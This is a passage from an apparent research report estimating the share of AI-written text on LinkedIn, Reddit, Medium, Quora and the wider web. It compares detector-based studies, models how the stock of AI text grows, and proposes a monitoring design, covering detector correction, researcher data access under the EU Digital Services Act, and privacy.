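LinkedIn had the highest share with both detectors. Originality.ai's detector gave an even higher figure, classing more than half of LinkedIn posts as likely AI, according to PPC Land's *Over half of LinkedIn posts are now likely AI*. That analysis left out posts under 100 words and counted any post scoring at least 0.5 as likely AI, a looser threshold than the 0.99 La Cava and colleagues used on Reddit.

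Medium's share of AI-generated articles may have stopped growing. OSM-Det flagged 37.0 percent of its articles in October 2024, while Pangram flagged 28 to 31 percent in spring 2026. GPTZero's public dashboard, *AI Vision*, puts Medium at 22.3 percent. But OSM-Det also counted AI-edited articles, and Medium limits the distribution of fully AI-generated stories, so readers see fewer of them than writers publish. Neither extension covered Quora, so these data cannot show whether Quora's share kept falling.

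Only GPTZero's data show a change over time. The share of LinkedIn posts it identified as AI-written rose from about 30 percent in March to 42 percent in July, according to *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle that covered more than 10 million posts. That is three percentage points a month, about as fast as Medium's growth in early 2023. The average for July to October was also 42 percent, so the share probably changed little after July.

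The rise across all sites is harder to interpret. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the overall share rose from 10 percent early in the year to 19 percent in July, then held at 18 to 19 percent. But the first figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the second also includes Facebook and YouTube. The proportion of scans from each of the original three sites could also have changed. Suppose the flagged share is always 42 percent on LinkedIn, 13 percent on X and 5 percent on Reddit. If LinkedIn accounts for 10 percent of scans, X for 30 percent and Reddit for 60 percent, the overall share is 11 percent. If those proportions change to 30, 40 and 30 percent, the overall share rises to 19 percent, even though the share on each site is the same.

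The LinkedIn-only figure avoids this problem, but it could still reflect a change in who uses the extension. GPTZero's data begin in February, so the March figure comes from the extension's earliest users, who may have followed different people than users who joined between then and July did.

GPTZero and Pangram both profit if readers think AI text is everywhere. GPTZero's dashboard places its figures beside a prompt to install its extension and a countdown, with a little over five years left, to the day the internet is entirely AI-generated. It also projects that LinkedIn could be nearly 100 percent AI-generated by 2031. But the share measured in GPTZero's December report hardly changed from July to October, which does not support a steady climb. The companies' commercial interest does not make their detectors wrong, but it affects which numbers they put in headlines, such as Pangram's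 41 percent for long LinkedIn posts instead of its 13.8 percent for everything it scanned.

Extension data also measure what certain readers see, which differs from both flow and stock. Spero told 404 Media that the Pangram figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install a detector are more likely to block or mute AI posters. One user told Bloomberg that he does not open flagged posts, and this might lead LinkedIn to show him fewer of them. The figures could also be too high, because people whose feeds are full of AI text have the most reason to install a detector.

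A site's ranking system can also make the share of AI text in readers' feeds differ from the share among new posts. Suppose 40 percent of new LinkedIn posts are machine-written and LinkedIn starts showing each of them half as often. The share in feeds drops to 25 percent (0.2 out of 0.8), while the share of new posts stays at 40 percent. LinkedIn announced in May 2026 that it would discourage AI content. At the end of July it removed its "enhance your post" writing tool and added a button for reporting AI slop (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The share GPTZero measured kept rising after the May announcement and levelled off around the time of the July changes. Hutchinson links the levelling-off to the platforms' measures, but it could also mean that most people inclined to use a chatbot on LinkedIn were already doing so.

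### Why Reddit's figures range from 2 to 15 percent

Estimates for Reddit vary mostly because they cover different kinds of text.

| Measured share | Texts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | Replies over 50 words, April–June 2026 | Spero |
| 4.4% | All posts and replies over 50 words, April–June 2026 | Spero |
| about 5% | Texts that GPTZero users saw, July–October 2026 | Cui |
| 11.6% | Posts that open a thread, over 50 words, April–June 2026 | Spero |
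| 14.7% | 497 posts of at least 50 words, 2025 | *15% of Reddit Posts are Likely AI-generated in 2025* |

Three of these figures come from the same detector in the same months. Replies made up 72 percent of the Reddit texts that Pangram scanned, so the overall share is about 0.72 × 1.9 + 0.28 × 11.6, or 4.6 percent, close to the 4.4 percent that Spero reports. The figure for Reddit can therefore look low or high depending on whether it covers replies or opening posts. Length explains only part of the gap between the two, because opening posts were still about five times as likely as replies of similar length to be AI-generated.

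Originality.ai's 14.7 percent also covers posts rather than replies. The company searched Reddit for 50 unrelated nouns, collected up to ten posts for each, and flagged 73 of the 497 posts. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the increase from 13 percent in 2024 could easily be chance. The company changed how it collected posts between the two years.

Its detector also seems to have had a high false-positive rate. *15% of Reddit Posts are Likely AI-generated in 2025* reports a rise of 146.3 percent between 2021 and 2024, which implies a share of about 5.3 percent in 2021, before ChatGPT. If the detector still wrongly flagged that proportion of human-written posts in 2025 and caught every machine-written one, the corrected share would be about 10 percent. That is near Pangram's 11.6 percent for opening posts, so the two companies disagree less than their headline figures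 suggest.

The definition of AI use can change the figure much more. Entrepreneur's *Tired of AI slop on your LinkedIn feed?* describes a review of public posts in July 2026 that found more than a moderate amount of AI use in 81 percent of 5,000 LinkedIn posts and just under half of 5,500 Reddit posts. LinkedIn disputed the findings. Even if they are right, they may include posts that a person wrote and a chatbot edited, which the other Reddit figures mostly leave out.

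Pangram may also have missed some machine-written replies, as the detectors that Ibrahim and Zaki tested on Reddit comments often did. There is no good evidence that the share among replies has grown much since 2024. Sun and colleagues' figures, once corrected, give roughly 1 percent of comments in July 2024, but the change of detector could explain the entire difference between 1 and 1.9 percent.

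### New pages on the wider web

Studies of the whole web use larger samples and longer periods. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled web pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025. They ran Pangram's detector on the longest paragraph of each English page, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By the first half of 2025, as much as 35 percent of new pages in a month were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT. The researchers chose Pangram's detector after testing four, then applied for and received a research grant from the company.

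Graphite's series extends nearly a year further and covers only articles and listicles. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* put the AI-generated share at 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9 percent in the last quarter and 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The sample has about 3,000 articles per quarter after ChatGPT's release, giving a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) presented the plateau as a sign that AI writing had levelled off.

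Graphite suggests that publishers stopped expanding AI content because they found that it ranks poorly in search results. The company, which sells marketing services, based this explanation on its own separate study and did not ask publishers. Alternatively, nearly everyone who wanted to produce articles with AI may already have been doing so by 2025.

Graphite drew its articles from a 2026 copy of the web and sorted them by publication date, which could hide a fall or a rise in the AI share. If sites that published AI articles in 2024 have since shut down more often than others, the true share in 2024 was higher than the estimate, and the share may have fallen since then. If owners have rewritten old human articles with a chatbot but kept the original dates, the estimates for earlier years would be too high, which could hide a rise.

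Such rewriting may explain why Graphite found that Pangram flagged 1.8 percent of articles dated before ChatGPT, while Spero puts Pangram's false-positive rate at about one in 10,000. Visokay and colleagues ran a newer version of Pangram on 20,100 pages that the Common Crawl web archive had saved before 2022, and it flagged two. Nobody could have rewritten those saved copies later, so Graphite's 1.8 percent probably includes real AI text with an old date. The lower error rate also suggests that most of the 1.9 percent of Reddit replies flagged by Pangram are not false positives, although forum replies differ from web pages.

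### All pages online

Estimates of the AI-written share are lower for all existing web pages than for newly published ones. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. They used 10,000 pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots since 2021. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35 percent.

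That 35 percent matches the result of Dolezal and colleagues, but Pew's figure covers pages published over more than three and a half years and still online in July 2026, while Dolezal's covers pages new in a given month. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset. If they were typical, and about 1 percent of older pages were false positives, only about a quarter of all pages would have to date from after ChatGPT's release to produce the overall 10 percent.

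Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI-generated or AI-edited text appeared on about 24 percent of pages in August 2026, with a 95 percent credible interval from 22.9 to 24.4 percent. Their sample contains 5.1 million pages in all languages, and the estimate corrects for the detector's false positives and false negatives. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

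Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8 percent for pages entirely in English, more than three times Pew's 10 percent for English pages, although both teams used the open version of Pangram. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, which left 58 percent of pages, while Pew describes no such cut-off. They also corrected for missed AI text, and the open detector caught only 72 percent of fully AI-generated English text in one large test. Multiplying 32.8 percent by 0.58 and 0.72 gives about 14 percent, close to Pew's figure.

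Growth has sped up in both studies. In Pew's figures for .com pages, the share rose by about one percentage point every six months from 2023 to 2025, then by 2.7 points to 9.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Pew did not correct for detector error, but it used the same detector and threshold throughout. Visokay and colleagues estimate the largest speed-up for bilingual pages, where the detector had wrongly flagged 28.5 percent of pages before 2022. Growth also rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year on pages entirely in English, where the detector had wrongly flagged only 4.5 percent.

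Most of this growth came from small sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many links they receive from other well-linked domains. The two lowest tiers, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for 79 percent of the increase since 2021. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in the lowest tier and 11.6 percent in the highest, which includes platforms such as WordPress.org and Vimeo. The rise in the stock of AI text is therefore weak evidence about how much forum members use AI.

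### How the stock can rise while the flow is level

Suppose that the number of pages online stays constant and that a fraction q of them disappears each year, with new pages taking their place. If AI-written pages disappear at the same rate as human ones and nobody rewrites old pages, then

stock this year = (1 − q) × stock last year + q × flow this year

The stock changes each year by q × (flow − last year's stock), so it rises whenever last year's stock is below the flow. The table uses a turnover of 20 percent a year and a flow that climbs for two years and then stays at 50 percent, roughly as in Graphite's data.

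| Year | Flow | Stock at the end of the year | Change in stock, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25% | 5.0% | +5.0 |
| 2024 | 45% | 13.0% | +8.0 |
| 2025 | 50% | 20.4% | +7.4 |
| 2026 | 50% | 26.3% | +5.9 |
| 2027 | 50% | 31.1% | +4.7 |
| 2028 | 50% | 34.8% | +3.8 |

In the model, the flow stops growing after 2025, but the stock keeps rising for years as new pages gradually replace those from before ChatGPT. The model also gives a stock of about 24 percent in August 2026, but that agreement is little evidence for the model, because the 20 percent turnover rate is invented and a different rate would give a different stock.

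The model does not explain why growth sped up. Once the flow is level, each year's increase should be smaller than the one before, because the gap between flow and stock is closing. But the average increase in the table rose from 6.5 points a year in 2023 and 2024 to about 6.8 from January 2025 to August 2026, and Visokay and colleagues found a rise from 4.6 to 8.1. Pew's jump in early 2026 is even harder to explain, because it came after Graphite's flow had been level for a year.

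With the same flow, turnover would have to rise from about 16 percent a year before 2025 to about 25 percent afterwards to close the gap. That is plausible if chatbots make new pages easier to publish, but neither study measured turnover. Owners may also be rewriting old pages with AI, which raises the stock without adding a new article. Or the flow may have levelled off for English articles while still rising for other kinds of page, such as shop listings and small-business sites, which Graphite left out.

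A forum usually keeps its old posts online when new ones arrive, so its stock of posts changes more slowly than this model suggests. A forum that adds 20 new posts for every 100 existing ones has a turnover of 20 out of 120, or 17 percent, and the percentage shrinks as the archive grows.

### Did any change of pace follow a release?

None of these studies tested whether a model release changed the pace. Bestvater and colleagues describe the trend as continuing while Claude and Gemini followed ChatGPT, but they did not check whether the pace changed at any date. Dolezal and colleagues published smoothed curves, which would blur a sudden jump. Visokay and colleagues report different growth rates before and after January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, but that date is the boundary between two periods they chose to compare. They state that the rates are averages between snapshots and do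 not show when the change happened.

Graphite's data are the best suited to ruling out a large effect. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the AI-generated share of new articles differed by only 1.3 percentage points between the first and last quarters of that year. Detection errors are unlikely to have hidden a jump, because each detector missed at most 0.4 percent of the test articles that Graphite generated with GPT-5. The release may still have changed which model publishers used without changing how many articles they generated.

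The AI share that GPTZero measured on LinkedIn had already been rising for months when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to paying subscribers on 9 July 2026. LinkedIn changed its writing tools later that month, and a monthly series for one site cannot separate the effects of the two changes. GPT-6 reached all ChatGPT users in early October, but the overall share GPTZero measured stayed at about 19 percent that month. Three weeks is a short time for an effect to appear, and the detector may have missed some of the new model's text.

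The LinkedIn posts that Wu and colleagues collected also cover GPT-5's release, from about two months before it to six months after. Because the researchers scored every post with the same program, they could test for a jump or a change in trend in August 2025. EditLens scores of posts by the same users would show whether existing users or newcomers caused it.

The stock is a poor measure of release effects. If a new model raised the flow from 50 to 60 percent overnight and turnover was 20 percent a year, the stock would gain only about two extra percentage points over the following year, or less than 0.2 points a month.

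## What monitoring would tell lasting adoption from a first surge?

Later figures can't extend the monthly series for Medium, Quora and Reddit past 2024, because they come from different detectors and samples. To find out whether chatbot use lasts, a research group would have to run the same study design for several years. Earlier studies have already tried most parts of such a design.

### Which communities and which posts

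The group would fix its list of communities at the start. If it picked the largest subreddits of 2026, it would miss any community that filled with machine-written posts and then emptied. Ibrahim and Zaki avoided this problem by choosing communities using only data from before ChatGPT. Each community had to date from December 2017 or earlier, have no gaps in its record, and have a median of at least 100 posts a month, with at least 50 in nine months out of ten. Of 157 candidates, 151 qualified.

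Their 90 hobby subreddits could also serve as controls, which help to identify changes that affect the whole site, such as a slow shift in how people write. They are weaker controls for the share than for post counts, because people can use chatbots to write hobby posts too. If the share rises by 10 points in advice communities and by 4 in hobby ones, the 6-point difference understates the rise. The group should therefore report both figures, each measured against that community's own baseline from before November 2022.

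Each month the monitoring group would sample the same number of opening posts and the same number of replies from every community, with the same minimum length. It needs to keep posts and replies separate because Pangram flagged Reddit's opening posts as AI-generated about six times as often as replies. With equal samples, a small subreddit counts as much as a large one, so the plain average describes the typical community. To describe the whole site, the group would weight each community by its number of posts.

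Monitoring would also collect each month's posts twice, once within a day of posting and again a month later. If machine-written posts are common in the first collection and rare in the second, moderators or the people who posted them deleted them. If they become rarer in the first collection too, members are probably submitting fewer, although automatic filters can remove a post within seconds, before the first collection.

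### How many posts it takes

Reddit's measured share stayed between 1.9 and 3.0 percent for well over a year, so a monitor there has to detect changes of about half a percentage point. The number of posts it needs in each of two periods is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two periods. The 1.96 sets the chance of reporting a change when there is none at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change at 80 percent. For a rise from 2.5 to 3.0 percent, n is about 16,800 posts in each period.

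That number treats every post as an independent draw. In practice, posts cluster: one subreddit may gain a few heavy chatbot users in a month when another bans them. Clustering multiplies the required sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of posts from each community, and ρ is the fraction of the variation that comes from communities moving independently of one another. Lasting differences between communities cancel out when the panel stays the same. The table uses an invented ρ of 0.01, so each community's share varies by about 1.6 percentage points around the common trend.

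| Posts per community in each period | Design effect | Posts needed in each period | Communities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 16,800 | 16,800 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 33,400 | 334 |
| 500 | 5.99 | 100,600 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 184,500 | 185 |

Scoring more posts from the same communities soon stops helping. Even with unlimited posts per community, the group would need about 168 communities. For this reason, Ibrahim and Zaki took at most 100 posts per community per month. With their 151 communities and the same ρ, a monitor could reliably detect a change of about three quarters of a point, but not half a point.

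Detector errors further increase the sample needed. If the detector catches 70 percent of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones, a rise in the true share from 2.5 to 3.0 percent becomes a rise in the measured share from 2.73 to 3.07 percent. To detect that smaller change, the group would need about 540 communities with 100 posts each, or 54,000 posts, even if the error rates were the same in every community and never changed.

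Combining three months of data from the same communities into a quarter gives more posts and averages out monthly noise, but it does not average out slow drift between the communities. In Ibrahim and Zaki's post counts, the communities drifted further apart the longer the gap between the two periods.

### Testing and replacing the detector

Whenever a widely used model comes out, the group would have it write posts and replies for real titles from before ChatGPT, then measure how many the detector catches. Some prompts should ask for short, casual replies, which are harder to catch. With 300 test posts and a sensitivity of 70 percent, the margin of error on the sensitivity is about five percentage points. For a measured share of 10 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the corrected share would be between 12.2 and 14.1 percent.

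The correction also depends on which models members use. If half of a forum's machine-written posts come from a model the detector catches 90 percent of the time and half from one it catches 30 percent of the time, the detector's overall sensitivity is 60 percent. A forum archive does not show those proportions, so the group would have to get them from surveys or chatbot companies and show how the result changes under other assumptions.

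When the detector changes, the group has to rescore the whole archive with the new version, including the baseline months. Otherwise the curve will have a step on the day of the switch. Rescoring can be inexpensive. Ibrahim and Zaki scored about half a million Reddit texts in roughly 2.5 hours on one graphics processor, and generating their test texts cost less than ten dollars. A commercial detector may cost far more, and its maker can retire a version, so the group would be wise to run an openly released detector alongside it.

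The group can rescore text only if it still has it. If it must delete the text, it can run the old and new detectors side by side for some months and use the overlap to link the two series. That link is reliable only for the models in use during the overlap, so it could misstate the share in 2023, when people used other models.

### Following authors

To distinguish people who try a chatbot once from those who keep using it, the group would follow a sample of accounts, including some that were active before ChatGPT and some that join each month. It would record the month of each account's first machine-written post and check whether more appear 3, 6, 12 and 24 months later. The group could then calculate how many people start each month and what fraction of them continue, the two quantities behind the share.

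One flagged post is poor evidence that a member has started using AI. If a member writes four long comments a month for a year and the detector wrongly flags 0.5 percent of human comments, the chance of at least one false flag is 21 percent. The chance of at least two is 2.4 percent, and of at least three, 0.2 percent. Counting someone as a user only after three flags removes nearly all such mistakes, as long as the errors are independent. They will not be independent for a person whose normal style sets off the detector, so the group should compare each account with its own posts from before ChatGPT, if it has any.

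Many accounts post too rarely to follow. On r/ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues found that 89,346 people wrote 137,154 posts. The median person posted once in three years, and first-time posters wrote about half of each day's posts. The LinkedIn study had the same problem, with a median of seven posts per author. It would be better to track replies, which regular members write more often, across all the communities in the panel. Some apparent newcomers will still be old members with new accounts, and a banned chatbot user who returns under another name will look like one person who stopped and another who started.

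### Fixing the dates before looking

Before scoring any posts from after ChatGPT's release, the group would publish its list of releases, the lag it expects after each, and its placebo dates. The list should distinguish models that free users could use immediately, such as GPT-4o, from models that few people could use. The expected lag could be one month for a new default model and six months for a new product.

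Testing many releases also makes false alarms more likely. With ten releases, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent if the tests are independent. Testing each at 0.5 percent lowers that chance to about 5 percent but raises the simple sample-size estimate from 16,800 to about 28,500 posts per period.

Researchers also need to explore the data, since they cannot foresee every problem in it. Ibrahim and Zaki used 40 percent of their communities for exploration and held back the other 60 percent. Relative to the controls, posts in informational subreddits rose by 8.8 percent in the held-out set and fell by 0.3 percent in the exploratory set. The two estimates are statistically compatible, but publishing only one would have made the result look more precise than it was.

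### A rule for calling adoption lasting

A rule for lasting adoption needs a minimum share and a time period. One workable rule defines the peak as the highest three-month average of the corrected share in the first year after a release. Adoption counts as lasting if the lower end of the corrected share's confidence interval stays above half that peak in every quarter of the next two years. For ChatGPT, the first year runs from December 2022 to November 2023 and the test from December 2023 to November 2025.

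Half is an arbitrary fraction, so the group should also report the result for a third and two thirds. Choosing the fractions before seeing the curve is more important. The rule takes the peak from the first year because otherwise a share that kept rising would reach a new peak every few months and the test would never end.

If the detector's sensitivity stays constant, it cancels out of the comparison with the peak, and only the false-positive rate matters. The measured halfway line is therefore the false-positive rate plus half the difference between that rate and the peak. For Quora, that is 1.36 + (38.95 − 1.36)/2, or 20.2 percent. The table applies a rough version of the rule to the monthly figures from Sun and colleagues, using single months instead of three-month averages.

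| Site | Highest month in the first year | Halfway line | Last measured share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 36% at most | 18.9% at most | 37.0% (October 2024) | Far above the line, but only 11 of 24 months observed |
| Quora | 38.95% (August 2023) | 20.2% | about 19.8% (autumn 2024) | Too close to call |

Medium was on course to pass when the data ended. Quora was slightly below its threshold, but the margin of error is about one point, and using a three-month average would lower both the peak and the threshold. The data from La Cava and colleagues on long Reddit comments end in December 2024, 13 months into the test, so they are also inconclusive for Reddit.

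The rule works only for the flow of new posts. The web-page estimates of Visokay and colleagues measure the stock, which was about 24 percent in August 2026. If people stopped publishing AI text entirely and a fifth of pages were replaced each year, the stock would still be 15.4 percent two years later, or 64 percent of its peak, which is enough to pass the test.

Two years is a minimum for three reasons. First, with one year of data, a summer drop could be seasonal or the start of a decline, and a second summer helps to tell which. Second, some communities respond late, as the medical preprints did. Third, slow declines look like stability at first. If 3 percent of a community's chatbot users stop each month and nobody replaces them, 69 percent remain after one year and 48 percent after two. Under the rule, that adoption would count as lasting after one year but not after two. At 2 percent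 a month, 62 percent remain after two years, and the share would not fall below half until almost three years had passed.

### Monitors that already exist

Dai and colleagues run a site that analyses r/ChatGPT and adds new posts every day. Their method, PuLSE, tracks what people post about. It begins with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to describe each post with a few topics from a fixed list, here of 64. They trained the first list on the 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release. As new posts arrive, the program runs two kinds of test:

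- whether the list still describes new posts about as well as the posts it learned from, with an error at most 5 percent higher;
- whether a topic that the researchers have chosen to watch has grown by more than 5 percent over its past average.

When a test of the first kind fails, the program learns a new list from all posts so far. This happened on 9 September 2023, 4 April 2024 and 18 April 2025. A topic that fails the second test triggers an alert.

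Ordinary significance tests would not work here, because running one every day will eventually produce a false alarm. PuLSE uses anytime-valid tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 10 percent and divided it among the topics they monitored.

When run on archived posts, PuLSE raised an alert on 29 October 2024 about posts on using ChatGPT for therapy. That was five and a half months after GPT-4o's release and months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect on users. The alert came well after the bend in May that the researchers found using the whole series, because enough evidence has to accumulate before a monitor can raise an alert.

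Nobody was monitoring in 2024, however, and Dai and colleagues already knew that therapy was the topic to test. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and few people would have thought that important. The quality of the topic list mattered more than the number of topics monitored. No test based on the first list, from early 2023, raised an alert about therapy.

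The same tests could track the share of machine-written posts, because they work for any average and the measured share is an average of ones and zeros. Monitoring for lasting adoption would also require a test for declines, since the published test detects only growth. Any alert would still require a check of the detector, because a new model can change the measured share overnight.

Visokay and colleagues' study of web pages comes closest to the sampling a monitor needs. They used the same sampling plan for 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. For each snapshot, they took every domain in the best-linked of their six tiers and a random sample of domains from the others, then drew pages at random from each selected domain. They weighted the results to match the actual number of pages of each type. The snapshots from before 2022 gave them a baseline for every type.

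They also tested five detectors on texts of known origin and used only two. One of them, Binoculars, caught 15 percent of machine-written text in the non-English test, so they ran it only on English pages. Someone monitoring a forum could copy all of this except the snapshots, which record what is online at one moment and do not track accounts.

### Getting the data

Reddit is about to make its data harder to access. According to company notices quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026), Reddit will end RSS, the feeds that list new posts automatically, on 13 November 2026. It will begin cutting off unregistered apps on 12 January 2027 and end the remaining public API access in March. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 14,000 apps have registered. Dai and colleagues collected their data partly through the API, so their daily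 monitor may need another source.

Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026) reports that Reddit is also closing its pages to people without accounts. A web archive that does not log in would then lose access to the threads too. Heitmann's *Arctic Shift*, an independent archive that Ibrahim and Zaki used, still offers years of old posts, which is enough for a baseline. Whether it can keep adding new ones depends on how it collects them.

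Reddit has a programme for academics, Reddit for Researchers. OpenMined, a partner in the programme, reports in *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* that the beta has dozens of participants, whose topics include detecting AI-generated content. Snurb (2025), in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*, reports that a speaker at an October 2025 conference complained that the promised programme had not appeared. Both accounts may be right, since a beta with a few dozen participants does little for other researchers.

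In its *Responsible Builder Policy*, Reddit tells researchers to re-run their queries on the latest data export, so that their findings reflect deletions. This protects people who delete their posts, but it also changes the figures for past months. If 50 of a month's 1,000 posts were machine-written, and moderators or authors later delete 20 of those and 50 human posts, the machine-written share for that month falls from 5 to 3.2 percent. A group that re-runs its queries every year would see old surges shrink in this way. To avoid confusion, it could save each month's totals at a fixed age, such as 30 days, and publish them beside the updated figures.

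European Union law offers another route. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has formally designated. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access:

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What is publicly accessible on the platform | Data that is not public |
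| Who can ask | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit organisations | Researchers at a research institution, after vetting |
| Who decides | The platform | The national regulator where the platform is established |
| Timing | Without undue delay, in real time where technically possible | A decision normally within 80 working days |

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under the Digital Services Act since 29 October 2025. Reddit became subject to the act only recently, and the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026) gives the company until January 2027 to comply. The legal right to Reddit's public data should therefore take effect about two months before the public API closes. LinkedIn was already on the July 2025 list of designated companies in Agence Europe's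 *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*, but Medium and Quora were not.

For non-public data, the law suits monitoring better than Reddit's own terms do. Platforms should not impose rules on how researchers store, refresh or delete the data, or limit the software they use, unless the regulator's request includes those conditions. A group could therefore keep the text and rescore it. It could also request data that no archive contains, such as posts that moderators removed. Until July 2026, LinkedIn offered a tool for rewriting posts. If the company kept records of which posts went through it, researchers would have thousands of real AI-edited posts for testing a detector.

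The main legal obstacle is that the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, consumer protection or mental well-being. Researchers may take only the data that this purpose requires. A study of chatbot answers about medicines fits easily, but a group that also wants data from 90 hobby subreddits would have to explain why it needs them as controls to measure the risk.

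The European Commission preliminarily found that X, Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers proper access to public data. It later fined X €120 million. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes a decision document that sets out how the Commission interprets Article 40.

Even where access exists, it can be slow and costly. Researchers apply through Meta for access to data from its platforms, and ICPSR's *SOMAR Newsletter* (2026) lists a fee of $371 a month for existing users of its secure computing environment. Three years would cost about $13,400. Researchers must also submit their own models for review before using them there, so each new version of a detector would require another request.

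### What chatbot companies' logs could add

Companies that run chatbots have records of use that detectors can only infer from wording. Company logs could show how many people asked for a Reddit reply each day, which model answered, and how many of those people asked again a month later. Daily figures could separate two releases that came two weeks apart, which monthly shares cannot do. The logs would also supply the mix of models needed for the detector correction.

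The little usage data that companies have published shows how much chat logs and community posts can differ. An OpenAI study cited by Dai and colleagues found that only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet emotional use came up in at least 30 percent of the complaints about GPT-5 on r/ChatGPT.

Chatbot logs do not show what people publish, however. Someone may ask for five drafts and post none, or paste an answer into a Reddit thread without telling the chatbot. Each company also sees only its own users, so if people switched from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI would see only a decline in use.

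ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine should also open its data to vetted researchers, though it is unclear whether a request for help with a forum post counts as part of a search service. Researchers could also ask volunteers to donate their chat histories, as others have done in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, though people who hide their chatbot use are unlikely to volunteer. If volunteers also shared their Reddit account names, researchers could match chats to posts and measure a detector's sensitivity on real cases.

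### The privacy cost of following authors

To follow accounts over time, researchers have to build a history of what each person wrote and when. Ibrahim and Zaki decided against this because their sample included communities for grief, abuse survivors and people in crisis, where a history could reveal who someone is. They never requested usernames, and after scoring a post they kept only its group, community, month, length and score. As a result, they could not tell whether the same people kept using chatbots, and could not have rescored the posts from the data they kept.

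A monitoring group could replace each username with a code and store only monthly counts of posts and flags. Codes alone do not make people anonymous, because the original posts may still be in public archives and an unusual posting pattern can be enough to match a code to a name. The group would need to keep the key that links names to codes in order to find and delete the records of anyone who asks, but a leak would then expose everyone.

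A leaked list of accounts flagged for chatbot use would also expose people to accusations, some of them false, because detectors wrongly flag some non-native speakers and others for their writing style. Many forums ban members for posting AI text, so people on the list could be banned for something they didn't do.

It may be safest for the researchers never to hold the histories. Under Article 40(4), a regulator can require that they work inside a secure environment, run by the platform or a third party, from which no data leaves. Researchers could run the detector there and take out only totals, such as the number of people who started using a chatbot in a given quarter and the number still using one a year later. They could also leave support communities out of the author sample, but would then know only those communities' monthly shares.
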